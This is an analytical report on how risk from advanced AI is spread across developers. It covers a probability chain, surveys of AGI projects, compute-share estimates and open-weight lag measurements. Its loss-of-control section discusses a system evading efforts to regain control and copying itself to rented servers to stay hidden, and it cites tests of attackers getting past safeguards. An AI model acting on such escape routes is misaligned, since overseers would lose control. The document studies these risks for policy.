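# How risk from advanced AI is distributed across developers, and how to estimate it

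## What it means to say that a developer carries a share of the risk

A few large companies have the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and other companies, universities and state-backed laboratories trail them by varying amounts. Researchers worry that advanced AI could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting in ways its operators can no longer stop. How that danger divides among developers matters in practice, because a regulator choosing whom to inspect, or a foundation funding safety research, would act differently if nearly all of it came from three companies than if it came from three hundred.

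Most surveys of experts have treated AI as one industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) went further and compared 24 kinds of risk, using a panel of 272 experts questioned in late 2025. The panel estimated that, if companies and governments carry on as they are, AI systems with dangerous capabilities have a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm over five years (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4%). Saeri and colleagues stress that this figure is an average of beliefs. It also covers every developer at once, so readers can't tell from it how much of the risk belongs to OpenAI and how much to a university laboratory.

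The word "catastrophe" also needs a definition. Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people. A developer's model might well be able to help criminals do $100 billion of damage but have almost no chance of harming 800 million people. An estimate of a developer's risk therefore has to specify both the harm and the period.

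### Projects, capabilities and how to compare them

A *project* here means an organised effort, in a company, university or state, to build advanced AI. One developer may run several. Google, for example, has its general Gemini models and a robotics line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by over 100 experts, uses "AI developer" more loosely, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI. That includes firms that only adjust somebody else's model, so a count of developers in this sense will be much higher than a count of projects.

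A *frontier developer* is one whose best model is among the most capable in the world at the time, so which developers qualify can change as models improve. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run models. Analysts measure the amount used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Compute is useful to track because chips and data centres are hard to hide, but it is only an input, and two projects with equal compute can produce models that differ in capability.

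A *dangerous capability* is an ability, such as advanced hacking or helping with biological weapons, that would let a system or its user cause mass harm. Developers and regulators often set a *capability threshold*, the level of such an ability at which they require more protection. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine what the model does. The developer cannot recall them after releasing them. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can also remove the safeguards from such a model far more easily than from one available only through the developer's service.

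For general ability, the usual yardstick in what follows is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI, a research organisation, computes for each model from many benchmarks, or standard tests. No benchmark works for long on its own: early models all score near zero, later ones all score near the maximum, and at either end it hardly separates a good model from a better one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, sets out a way to stitch benchmarks together. Where some models have taken two tests, their results show which test is harder, and that links models which never sat the same one. The fitted curve is logistic:

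expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. If s is 0.2, a value invented for this example, a model whose capability is ten points above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 88%.

Epoch AI scaled the index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One drawback for risk work is that a highly specialised model can score low and still be very capable in its own field. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them more heavily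 for the benchmarks than other developers do, in which case the index understates how far behind those models are. Epoch AI discloses that Google DeepMind, one of the developers it ranks, funded the paper, though Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

### A chain of three events

Three things have to happen for a project to cause a catastrophe, since a capable model does no harm just by existing. Each is labeled with a letter here.

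- *Arrival* (A): the project builds a system with the dangerous capability.
- *Breach* (B): the capability gets past the developer's protection and into harmful use. Users may talk their way around the safeguards, thieves may take the weights, or the system itself may act against its operators.
- *Catastrophe* (C): nobody contains the harm before it passes the chosen size.

The probability for one project, one kind of harm and one period is then

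P(catastrophe from the project) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the upright bar means "given that". The conditions are easy to skip over and do real work. P(B | A) is a different thing from the developer's security record so far. It is the chance of a breach in a world where the developer already has the dangerous system, when spies have more reason to break in and the developer may (or may not) have hired more guards.

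Consider the risk that an invented project, North, contributes to a biological attack that kills more than a million people within five years. Suppose North has a 60% chance of building a model that could give decisive help with such an attack. If it does, suppose there is a 12% chance that someone with the intent gets that help, by trickery or theft. If that happens too, suppose there is a 5% chance that screening, quarantine and medicine all fail to keep deaths under a million. The product is 0.60 × 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.0036, or about one in 280. The breach and containment figures could easily each be too low by a factor of three, in which case the product is too low by a factor of nine and the true figure is about 3%.

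There is evidence for each factor, but rarely in the form an estimate needs. On breaches, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update in the series that Bengio chairs, reports a test in which sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have a 7% chance of success, and at least one of a hundred would almost certainly succeed. But they probably aren't independent, and a company that monitors its users can ban someone long before the hundredth attempt. Getting past a filter also isn't the same as obtaining a weapon. The result therefore helps estimate P(B | A) but doesn't determine its value.

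The evidence for containment is weaker still. Bengio and colleagues describe measures such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling vaccines and isolating infected computer networks, but they found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-related harms. Containment also depends largely on people outside the project, such as those who run a country's hospitals, and a developer has much less influence over them than over its own safeguards.

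The factors should be kept separate because projects with equal capability can differ enormously in the rest of the chain. If North published its weights and the chance of a breach rose from 12% to an invented 50%, its total would rise from 0.36% to 1.5% with no change in what the model can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mild real case, in which two products share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Both would get the same capability score, but P(B | A) has to be estimated separately for each.

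### Being first, arriving at all, and doing the harm

Much of the public discussion concerns who is ahead, but the answer depends on the ability measured, the index and the date. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. By November 2026 newer versions had replaced both, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places those two successors at the top of the index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took the lead on a rival index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in the same month.

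The chance that a project will ever reach a given capability is different from the chance that it will get there first. Only one project can be first (ties aside), so the chances of being first add up to at most 100% across all projects, while the chances of ever getting there can add up to more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five projects each have an 80% chance of reaching some level within ten years. Their chances add up to 400%, which means that four of them should be expected to get there. One of the five might have only a 5% chance of being first, and an analyst who used that 5% as P(A) in the chain would understate the project's risk sixteenfold.

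Whose system does the harm depends on the whole chain of events leading to it. The first project to build an advanced system may guard it well, and the ninth may post its weights online. Even after the harm occurs, it can be unclear whose system was responsible. For example, one company may train an open-weight model, a second may modify it, and a criminal may run the result on rented machines. Dividing the blame requires a rule, which determines each project's *risk share*. A project's *marginal risk*, by contrast, is how much the total risk would fall if that project did not exist and the others did. It can be close to zero even for a project with a large risk share, if another developer's model would have served the criminal just as well.

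### Why the type of harm changes the answer

Bengio and colleagues define a *loss of control* scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They give three conditions, which fit the chain well. The first is that the system has sufficient capability, which is arrival. The other two are that it has a propensity to use that capability against human control and that its environment gives it enough access and permissions to do so. Together, these two make a breach. The lack of a clear path to regaining control corresponds to failed containment.

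*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a system by people to cause harm. The system may work exactly as its maker designed it.

The argument for linking loss of control to the leading projects is that a system would have to overcome defenders who can use AI of their own. Bengio and colleagues list evading other actors' attempts to regain control among the abilities it would need. A system two years behind the frontier would face defenders with better tools than its own, while a system at the frontier might not. The required capability is therefore relative, and only a few projects are near the top at any moment. The argument's weak point is its assumption that defenders will have the best models in place and working. If a system only needs to copy itself to rented servers and stay hidden, a later project with an equally capable system and sloppier supervision would be just as dangerous as the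 first. Experts do not agree on which combination of abilities would suffice, so it remains an open question whether this risk is concentrated in the leading projects.

Misuse mostly works the other way. Releasing a better chatbot does not make a known pathogen harder to produce. Once one model can supply the missing help, every later model at that level can too, so the estimate should include every project that ever reaches it. Hacking is a partial exception. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which the company restricts to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS. If the browser's makers repair those flaws and users install the repairs, a project that reaches the same skill a year later will find fewer left to exploit.

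A second invented project, South, shows how much this matters. South is smaller than North, trails it, and publishes its weights.

| Invented case | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(C given A and B) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, biological misuse | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.36% |
| South, biological misuse | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.75% |
| North, loss of control | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60% |
| South, loss of control | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.075% |

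South is twice as dangerous as North for misuse, despite being half as likely to arrive, but North is eight times as dangerous for loss of control. The misuse result would reverse if South arrived late enough for better screening and vaccines to cut the containment figure from 0.05 to 0.02, because South's total would then drop to 0.30%, below North's.

A single event can fall under both headings. For example, a thief who runs a stolen model without supervision may lose control of it. Grey and Segerie also describe systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or the slow concentration of power, which no single actor intends and which can arise without any individual system behaving badly. The chain is of little use for these risks, because there may be no particular project whose breach caused the harm.

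### A few dangerous projects, or a wide field

One view is that most of the risk comes from a small number of frontier developers. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps most organisations out. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adds that frontier models may help build even more dangerous systems, and calls for coordinated safety measures at the frontier. If this view is right, a handful of companies could remove most of the risk by agreeing on what to do, and anyone who wanted to reduce it would know which companies to approach.

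On the other picture, the frontier is only where dangerous abilities appear first. Less well-funded groups then reach the same level, and open-weight models, which have trailed the leaders by less than a year on general benchmarks, make those abilities available to anyone with suitable hardware. Some of the danger may never have been at the frontier. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the Bengio report of the same name, relays that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open source, which is about one in seven of the top tools. Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. A general index like the ECI can miss specialised models like these, though a rating of high potential for misuse is far from showing that anyone could make a weapon with them.

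*Beyond the binary*, from the think tank CFG, cites a larger count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost double the year before. But a GitHub project can be a weekend's work on top of someone else's model, and few of them are likely to be organised efforts to build advanced AI. The count does suggest how many people could obtain and alter a capable model once its weights are public.

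## Listing the projects and measuring their resources

The chain of arrival, breach and catastrophe covers one project at a time, so estimating the total risk first requires a list of projects. Researchers have made such lists in two main ways. Some search for groups that say they aim to build advanced AI, and others count the models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The results differ so much that part of the argument over whether risk is concentrated or widespread is about which projects belong on the list.

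### Counting declared aims

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, written by Seth Baum in 2017, was the first survey of such projects to look at ethics, risk and policy. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Baum went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of a specialist journal, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists. He also ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar, and followed up leads from all these sources. He found 45 active projects in 30 countries.

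Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise with a wider search, adding Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub, and suggestions from readers of the first survey. It found 72 projects in 37 countries.

The field gained only two projects between 2017 and 2020, although the count rose by 60%, from 45 to 72. The other 25 were added because the wider search also found projects that were already active in 2017 and that Baum had missed. The team therefore raised the 2017 figure from 45 to 70. Of those 70 projects, 57 were still active in 2020, and 15 new ones had started.

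That revision is the best evidence for the team's warning that 72 is a lower bound. They used only openly published information, searched mainly in English, and collected most of their data between June and September 2020. They could easily have missed a project that published nothing or published only in Chinese. The 2017 search missed at least 25 of 70 projects, and nobody knows how many the 2020 search missed.

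Counting declared aims can also overstate the number of projects, because a group can declare an aim without doing much to pursue it. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many groups that said they focused on AGI but showed little other sign of working on it, and excluded them from the 72. Even among the 72, the largest projects had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. The four largest were OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and two academic brain-research projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Of these, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers today, so a large staff and a stated aim were poor predictors of which projects would get ahead. Anthropic and xAI were founded too late to be included, in 2021 and 2023.

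The surveys remain useful for finding small and unusual projects. They also recorded that about half of the 72 projects published their code and that most were not active on safety, which is relevant to the chance of a breach. But an analyst who gave all 72 the same chance of building a dangerous system would treat a handful of academics as equal to DeepMind.

### Counting large training runs

A large training run is harder for a developer to fake than an ambition. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will pass various levels of training compute by the end of 2028. The forecast is based on the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models for which training compute had been estimated.

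1. They project the total compute available for AI work. Past data implied growth of 6.3 times a year and another researcher's detailed forecast implied 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, so the median is 0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3, or about 4.1 times a year.
2. They assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models for users, experiments and other work.
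3. They assume that the largest training run of each year takes somewhere between 5% and 50% of the training compute, with about 16% as the middle value.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the past, each tenfold step up in size received roughly ten times as much compute in total, so about 90% goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. A computer then draws models at random in each size range until it has used up that range's compute.

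Repeating this 1,000 times with different draws gives a range of outcomes. The forecast is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP (both are 90% intervals). The number of models added grows each year, but if the count includes only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run up to that point, the median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year.

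The table gives the medians. The third row is each year's total above 10^25 FLOP minus the previous year's, which is only roughly right for medians.

| Median forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| All models so far above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New that year above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| New that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

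For 2028 alone, the count is about 48 with a fixed threshold and 15 with one that moves up with the largest run. This threefold difference widens every year, because the first count keeps growing while the second stays low. The elevenfold difference between 165 and 15 overstates the effect of the threshold, since 165 is a running total and 15 covers a single year.

### Why the moving count stays flat

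The steadiness of the moving count owes a lot to the third step of the method. Let T be the year's total training compute and L the share that the largest run takes, so that the largest run has size L × T. About 0.9T goes to models between a tenth of that size and the full size. Suppose, as a simplification for this check, that those models are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The average one is then about 0.39 times the size of the largest, and the number of models is roughly

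0.9T / (0.39 × L × T) = 2.3 / L

T cancels, so the growth of compute doesn't affect the result. With L at 16%, the formula gives 14 models, close to the published median. With L at 5% it gives 46, and with L at 50% it gives about five. The forecast of 14 to 16 therefore depends mostly on L.

Kumar and Manning gave low values of L more weight for 2025 to 2028 than for earlier years because they expected more developers to train models at the largest scale, citing newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral. If a few companies instead train much larger models than the rest, L will be higher and the count lower. Past counts are only a modest guide. The number within a factor of ten of the frontier was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

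They also ran the model on those four years. Every actual count fell inside its 90% interval, but this was a limited test because they had fitted the model to data that included the same years, and some intervals were very wide. For AI models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, for example, the interval ran from 36 to 128 and the actual count was 54. The check for 2024 is better because that year was outside the fitted data. It estimated 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP and the database held 24, though Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value.

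The right threshold for a risk estimate depends on the harm. A fixed threshold suits most misuse, while one based on distance from the frontier suits loss-of-control scenarios in which a system has to outmatch its defenders. Kumar and Manning make a similar point about regulation, where the better kind of threshold depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or the amount relative to the frontier.

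Either way, these are counts of models, and a developer may release several in a year. If each project near the top released three (an invented figure), 15 models would come from five projects. But the database leaves out many models that few people cite or use. These omissions matter little near the frontier, where nearly every model attracts notice, and much more a hundredfold below it.

### The EU's threshold and its list

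Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds, and notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

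The law requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026, includes this duty but no list. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives the threshold and describes it as under review, but names no models. An analyst can take the legal test from these pages but will need to find the models it covers elsewhere.

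Two news reports give some indication of the scale. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Later that year, after its enforcement powers had begun in August, the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The requests concerned possible copyright violations as well as safety, so these companies should not all be counted as developers of the most dangerous models.

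Even a complete EU list would not match a worldwide count. Kumar and Manning's figures include models released only outside the EU, such as in China, where the Act would not apply. The EU rules may also cover companies that modify somebody else's model, and the forecast leaves those companies out.

### Measuring how evenly the compute is divided

A list of names treats a giant and a beginner alike. The *effective number of projects* corrects for this by giving larger projects more weight. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the projects' shares of some resource, then

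effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Five projects with 20% each have an effective number of exactly 5. If one project has 80% and the other four have 5% each (invented shares), the sum of the squared shares is 0.65 and the effective number is about 1.5.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best public figures for this calculation. It estimates the compute that five developers used at the end of 2025. The unit is the *H100-equivalent*, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides that chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. One Google TPUv7, for instance, counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The estimates cover research, training and *inference* (running finished models for users).

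| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

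The medians add up to about 6.13 million H100-equivalents. The squares of the five developers' shares add up to 0.222, and 1 / 0.222 is about 4.5, so the compute is about as concentrated as if 4.5 developers held equal amounts.

The intervals are wide because the companies disclose little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how each estimate works. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from this by assuming that OpenAI rents Nvidia's chip models in roughly the proportions Nvidia sells them. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, the two methods agree less well, at 506,000 and 384,000.

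Anthropic's figure rests on weaker evidence, starting with a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplies about 1,377 megawatts by 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a rate that allows for Anthropic's heavy use of Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips, and gets 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Reported spending suggests a lower total, since Anthropic paid only about 42% as much as OpenAI for cloud computing in 2025. But its chips may have been cheaper, or many of them may have arrived late in the year. The data centres Amazon has built for Anthropic account for perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rents many other chips, so a total above a million is plausible.

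Google DeepMind's compute is hard to estimate because it is unclear how much of Google's hardware it gets. Epoch AI puts Google's whole stock at about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which about 3.4 million were running. Google says that roughly half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other, which comes to 46% of the running hardware, or about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The figure for Meta also depends on a guess, because its advertising and recommendation systems use many chips too, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of the split rough. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval, and most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres in Memphis.

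The effective number is not very sensitive to these errors. If the true values were at the top of the interval for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and at the bottom for the other three, the effective number would be about 3.6. An analyst can be fairly sure that no single company dominated this group at the end of 2025, but much less sure which one had the most compute.

### How much of the world's compute the five used

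The effective number of 4.5 describes only the five developers on the list, and it could not exceed five however many other projects exist. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the largest US developers so far, because its researchers know the American industry best. Adding three Chinese laboratories with a hypothetical 300,000 H100-equivalents each would raise the effective number to 5.7.

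Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, despite their prominence, the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though its estimates are labelled more tentative than usual. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. If they start work three months after sale, about 16 million were running, and the five's 6.13 million were 38% of that total. If the delay is six months, only 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. The 51% figure is probably too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the number of chips that Google and Meta had in operation, and so lower the estimates for their laboratories.

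If many tiny users shared the other 62%, the effective number of users of AI compute worldwide would be about 31, compared with four and a half among the developers alone. But much of that 62% probably goes to uses such as recommending videos, generating images and running open-weight models that other people trained, rather than to building advanced AI. The developers' own shares are therefore the better guide to the chance of building a frontier system. The wider figure is more relevant to how many organisations could start a project if they chose to, or run a capable model once they had a copy.

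Developers use only part of their own compute to build new systems. OpenAI used more of its compute for research and development than for inference in 2024, but split it about evenly between the two in 2025. Two developers with the same total compute could therefore train new models at very different speeds.

### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use and rent them from cloud companies instead. Counting chips by owner can therefore give quite different results from counting them by developer. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of these owners, only Google and Meta also have a laboratory among the five developers above.

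Epoch AI estimates chip ownership by dividing chipmakers' sales among buyers, using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending figures. When a developer rents chips, the ownership estimates assign them to the cloud company and the user estimates assign them to the developer, so adding the two together would count the same chips twice. Using ownership to measure the projects would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic almost entirely, and would attribute to Google chips that it rents to Anthropic.

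Ownership does matter for working out who could cut a project off. A cloud company can refuse to renew a contract, and a government can ask it for information about a customer. Several projects may also depend on the same few cloud companies, which makes them less independent than they appear in a list of developers.

Rental agreements can also quickly change how much compute each developer can use, even though the chips keep the same owner. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Moving that amount from xAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures, with everything else unchanged, would lower the effective number from 4.5 to 4.2.

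There is also some uncertainty over who counts as a chip's user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI didn't pay for them and probably didn't control them. It includes the equivalent chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them. This choice could change either developer's estimate by 10 to 25%.

### Where the shares are heading

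Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hold a growing share of the world's AI compute. Together they had around 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold in each of the previous two years, while the world's total grew about threefold in 2025. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $30 billion by the end of March, so it could afford to rent far more compute.

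Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead with a simplified example in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. At that point, the effective number of users worldwide could be at most about 3.1, even if the two had equal shares and thousands of others split the remaining 20%.

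Their growth would probably slow before then. The companies are growing partly by taking up compute that others now use, and once they have most of it, they can grow only about as fast as the industry makes and installs chips. Spending on AI data centres and chips was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI doubts that it could keep more than doubling every year unless AI greatly sped up economic growth. Other large developers may also hold on to their shares of compute. Still, the trend is at odds with Kumar and Manning's expectation that more and more developers would train models at the largest scale. If Epoch AI is right, L will tend to rise and the number of models near the frontier will fall below the 14 to 16 they expected.

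### What the lists miss

The most obvious gap in a list of projects is a secret government project. Fitzgerald and colleagues found nine projects with military connections in 2020, mostly in basic research, and no major military effort to build AGI for strategic advantage. They relied only on open publications, which would probably not have revealed a secret programme.

Chips and electricity are harder to hide, which puts some limit on how large a secret project could be. A project with as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would need nearly two gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and someone would probably notice the power lines. A smaller project would be much easier to overlook. OpenAI had only about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, about nine months after it released GPT-4. That is about 1% of the compute that the five developers did not use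 two years later. The 90% interval for Google's chip stock alone spans 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so a project the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2023 would fall within the margin of error.

The ownership estimates also don't show what each owner is doing. Epoch AI places a significant minority of the world's compute in an "Other" category, which includes smaller cloud companies, firms that buy their own chips, and scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories. It groups Chinese buyers together and estimates smuggled chips separately. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which count towards the foreign owner's total.

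Kumar and Manning count only released models, so a system that a developer uses internally for months does not appear, even if it is the most capable in the world. Estimates of compute use reflect unreleased work better because they include research as well as finished products. Regulators may know more than the public, since the European Commission requires providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

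Any compute threshold works worst for projects that need little compute. A specialised biological model may be dangerous at a small fraction of 10^25 FLOP, and a group that found a much more efficient way to train general models could come near the frontier without a large stock of chips. Searching for declared aims is more likely to find such a group, if it publishes something. It makes sense to use both methods and list every project that either one finds.

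Two searches can also help to estimate how many projects both have missed, much as biologists estimate a wild population by catching animals twice. Suppose one team finds 50 projects and another, working independently, finds 40, with 25 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's projects, which suggests that it finds about half of all projects. Its 40 projects would then be about half of the total, making the total about 80. The teams found 65 between them, so both would have missed about 15.

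The two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute can't be used for this calculation, because the 2020 team began with the 2017 list, so the searches were not independent. The method also assumes that every project has some reasonable chance of being found. That may be true of a small company in São Paulo with a website in Portuguese, but not of a military laboratory that publishes nothing. The analyst has to add a separate entry for hidden projects, with wide ranges for the guessed number of projects and the guessed chance that each succeeds.

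## Measuring how fast a capability spreads beyond its first developer

An analyst with a list of projects still has to judge how soon the later ones will be able to do what the leaders can do now. If a dangerous capability stayed with its first developer for five years, the other projects would have almost no chance of reaching it in that time, and far fewer of them would need their own estimates than if it spread in five months. The *lag* is the time between the first model reaching a level of capability and a later group producing a model that reaches it.

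Most measurements compare open-weight models with *closed models*, which people can use only through a service that the developer controls. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so the data are fairly good. The comparison also matters for misuse, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that somebody else is running.

### Reading a lag from two sets of scores

An analyst measures a lag by finding when a leading model first reached the follower's score and counting the time from then until the follower's release. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 on 18 November. If those were the only closed models, Gemini 3 Pro would have been the first to pass 151.6, and the lag would be five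 months.

If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.7 points lower, it would have fallen just short of GPT-5, and the lag would be more than eight months. Noise in the tests could easily cause a change of that size, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the model runs from 148.4 to 159.3. One model's lag is a poor guide, so Epoch AI's May 2026 measurement averages the lag over many days.

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
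2. Find the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that one. To judge this, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, it counts as having caught up.
3. Count the time since that date, and average over all the days.

The average lag was four months. On the same days, the open-weight models were 8 points behind on average (90% interval 7 to 11).

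In October 2025 Epoch AI had reported an average gap of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap had sometimes closed completely, as it did for a while in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model. The two measurements used somewhat different calculations, so the rise to four months is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

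### Why eight points can mean four months or six

Dividing the 8-point gap by the frontier's recent pace, which Epoch AI has put at about 15 points a year, seems to give a different answer of about 6.4 months.

The difference comes mainly from the rule for catching up. An open-weight model that is probably a little worse than a closed one still counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Epoch AI says the lag would be six months if the rule required a strictly higher score. Four months is therefore the better estimate of how soon followers might have caught up, and six months is the better estimate of how soon they probably did.

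Even with the rule settled, the division can mislead because it assumes that the frontier climbs steadily, when in practice it jumps when a developer releases a new model. Suppose the leaders jump eight points in mid-November, and neither they nor the followers improve again before the end of May. On 1 January the followers match the leaders' level from a month and a half earlier, and on 31 May they match the level from six and a half months earlier. The average lag over those five months is four months. But the gap is eight points throughout, which the division converts to 6.4 months, the time a steady climb would have taken to cover eight points. Epoch AI's window was also only five months, short enough for a single large release to shift the average.

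### The gap in hacking skills

The ECI measures general ability, but the risk of misuse depends on particular dangerous skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured the lag in hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026). AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The easiest 18 tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 require at least ten years of experience.

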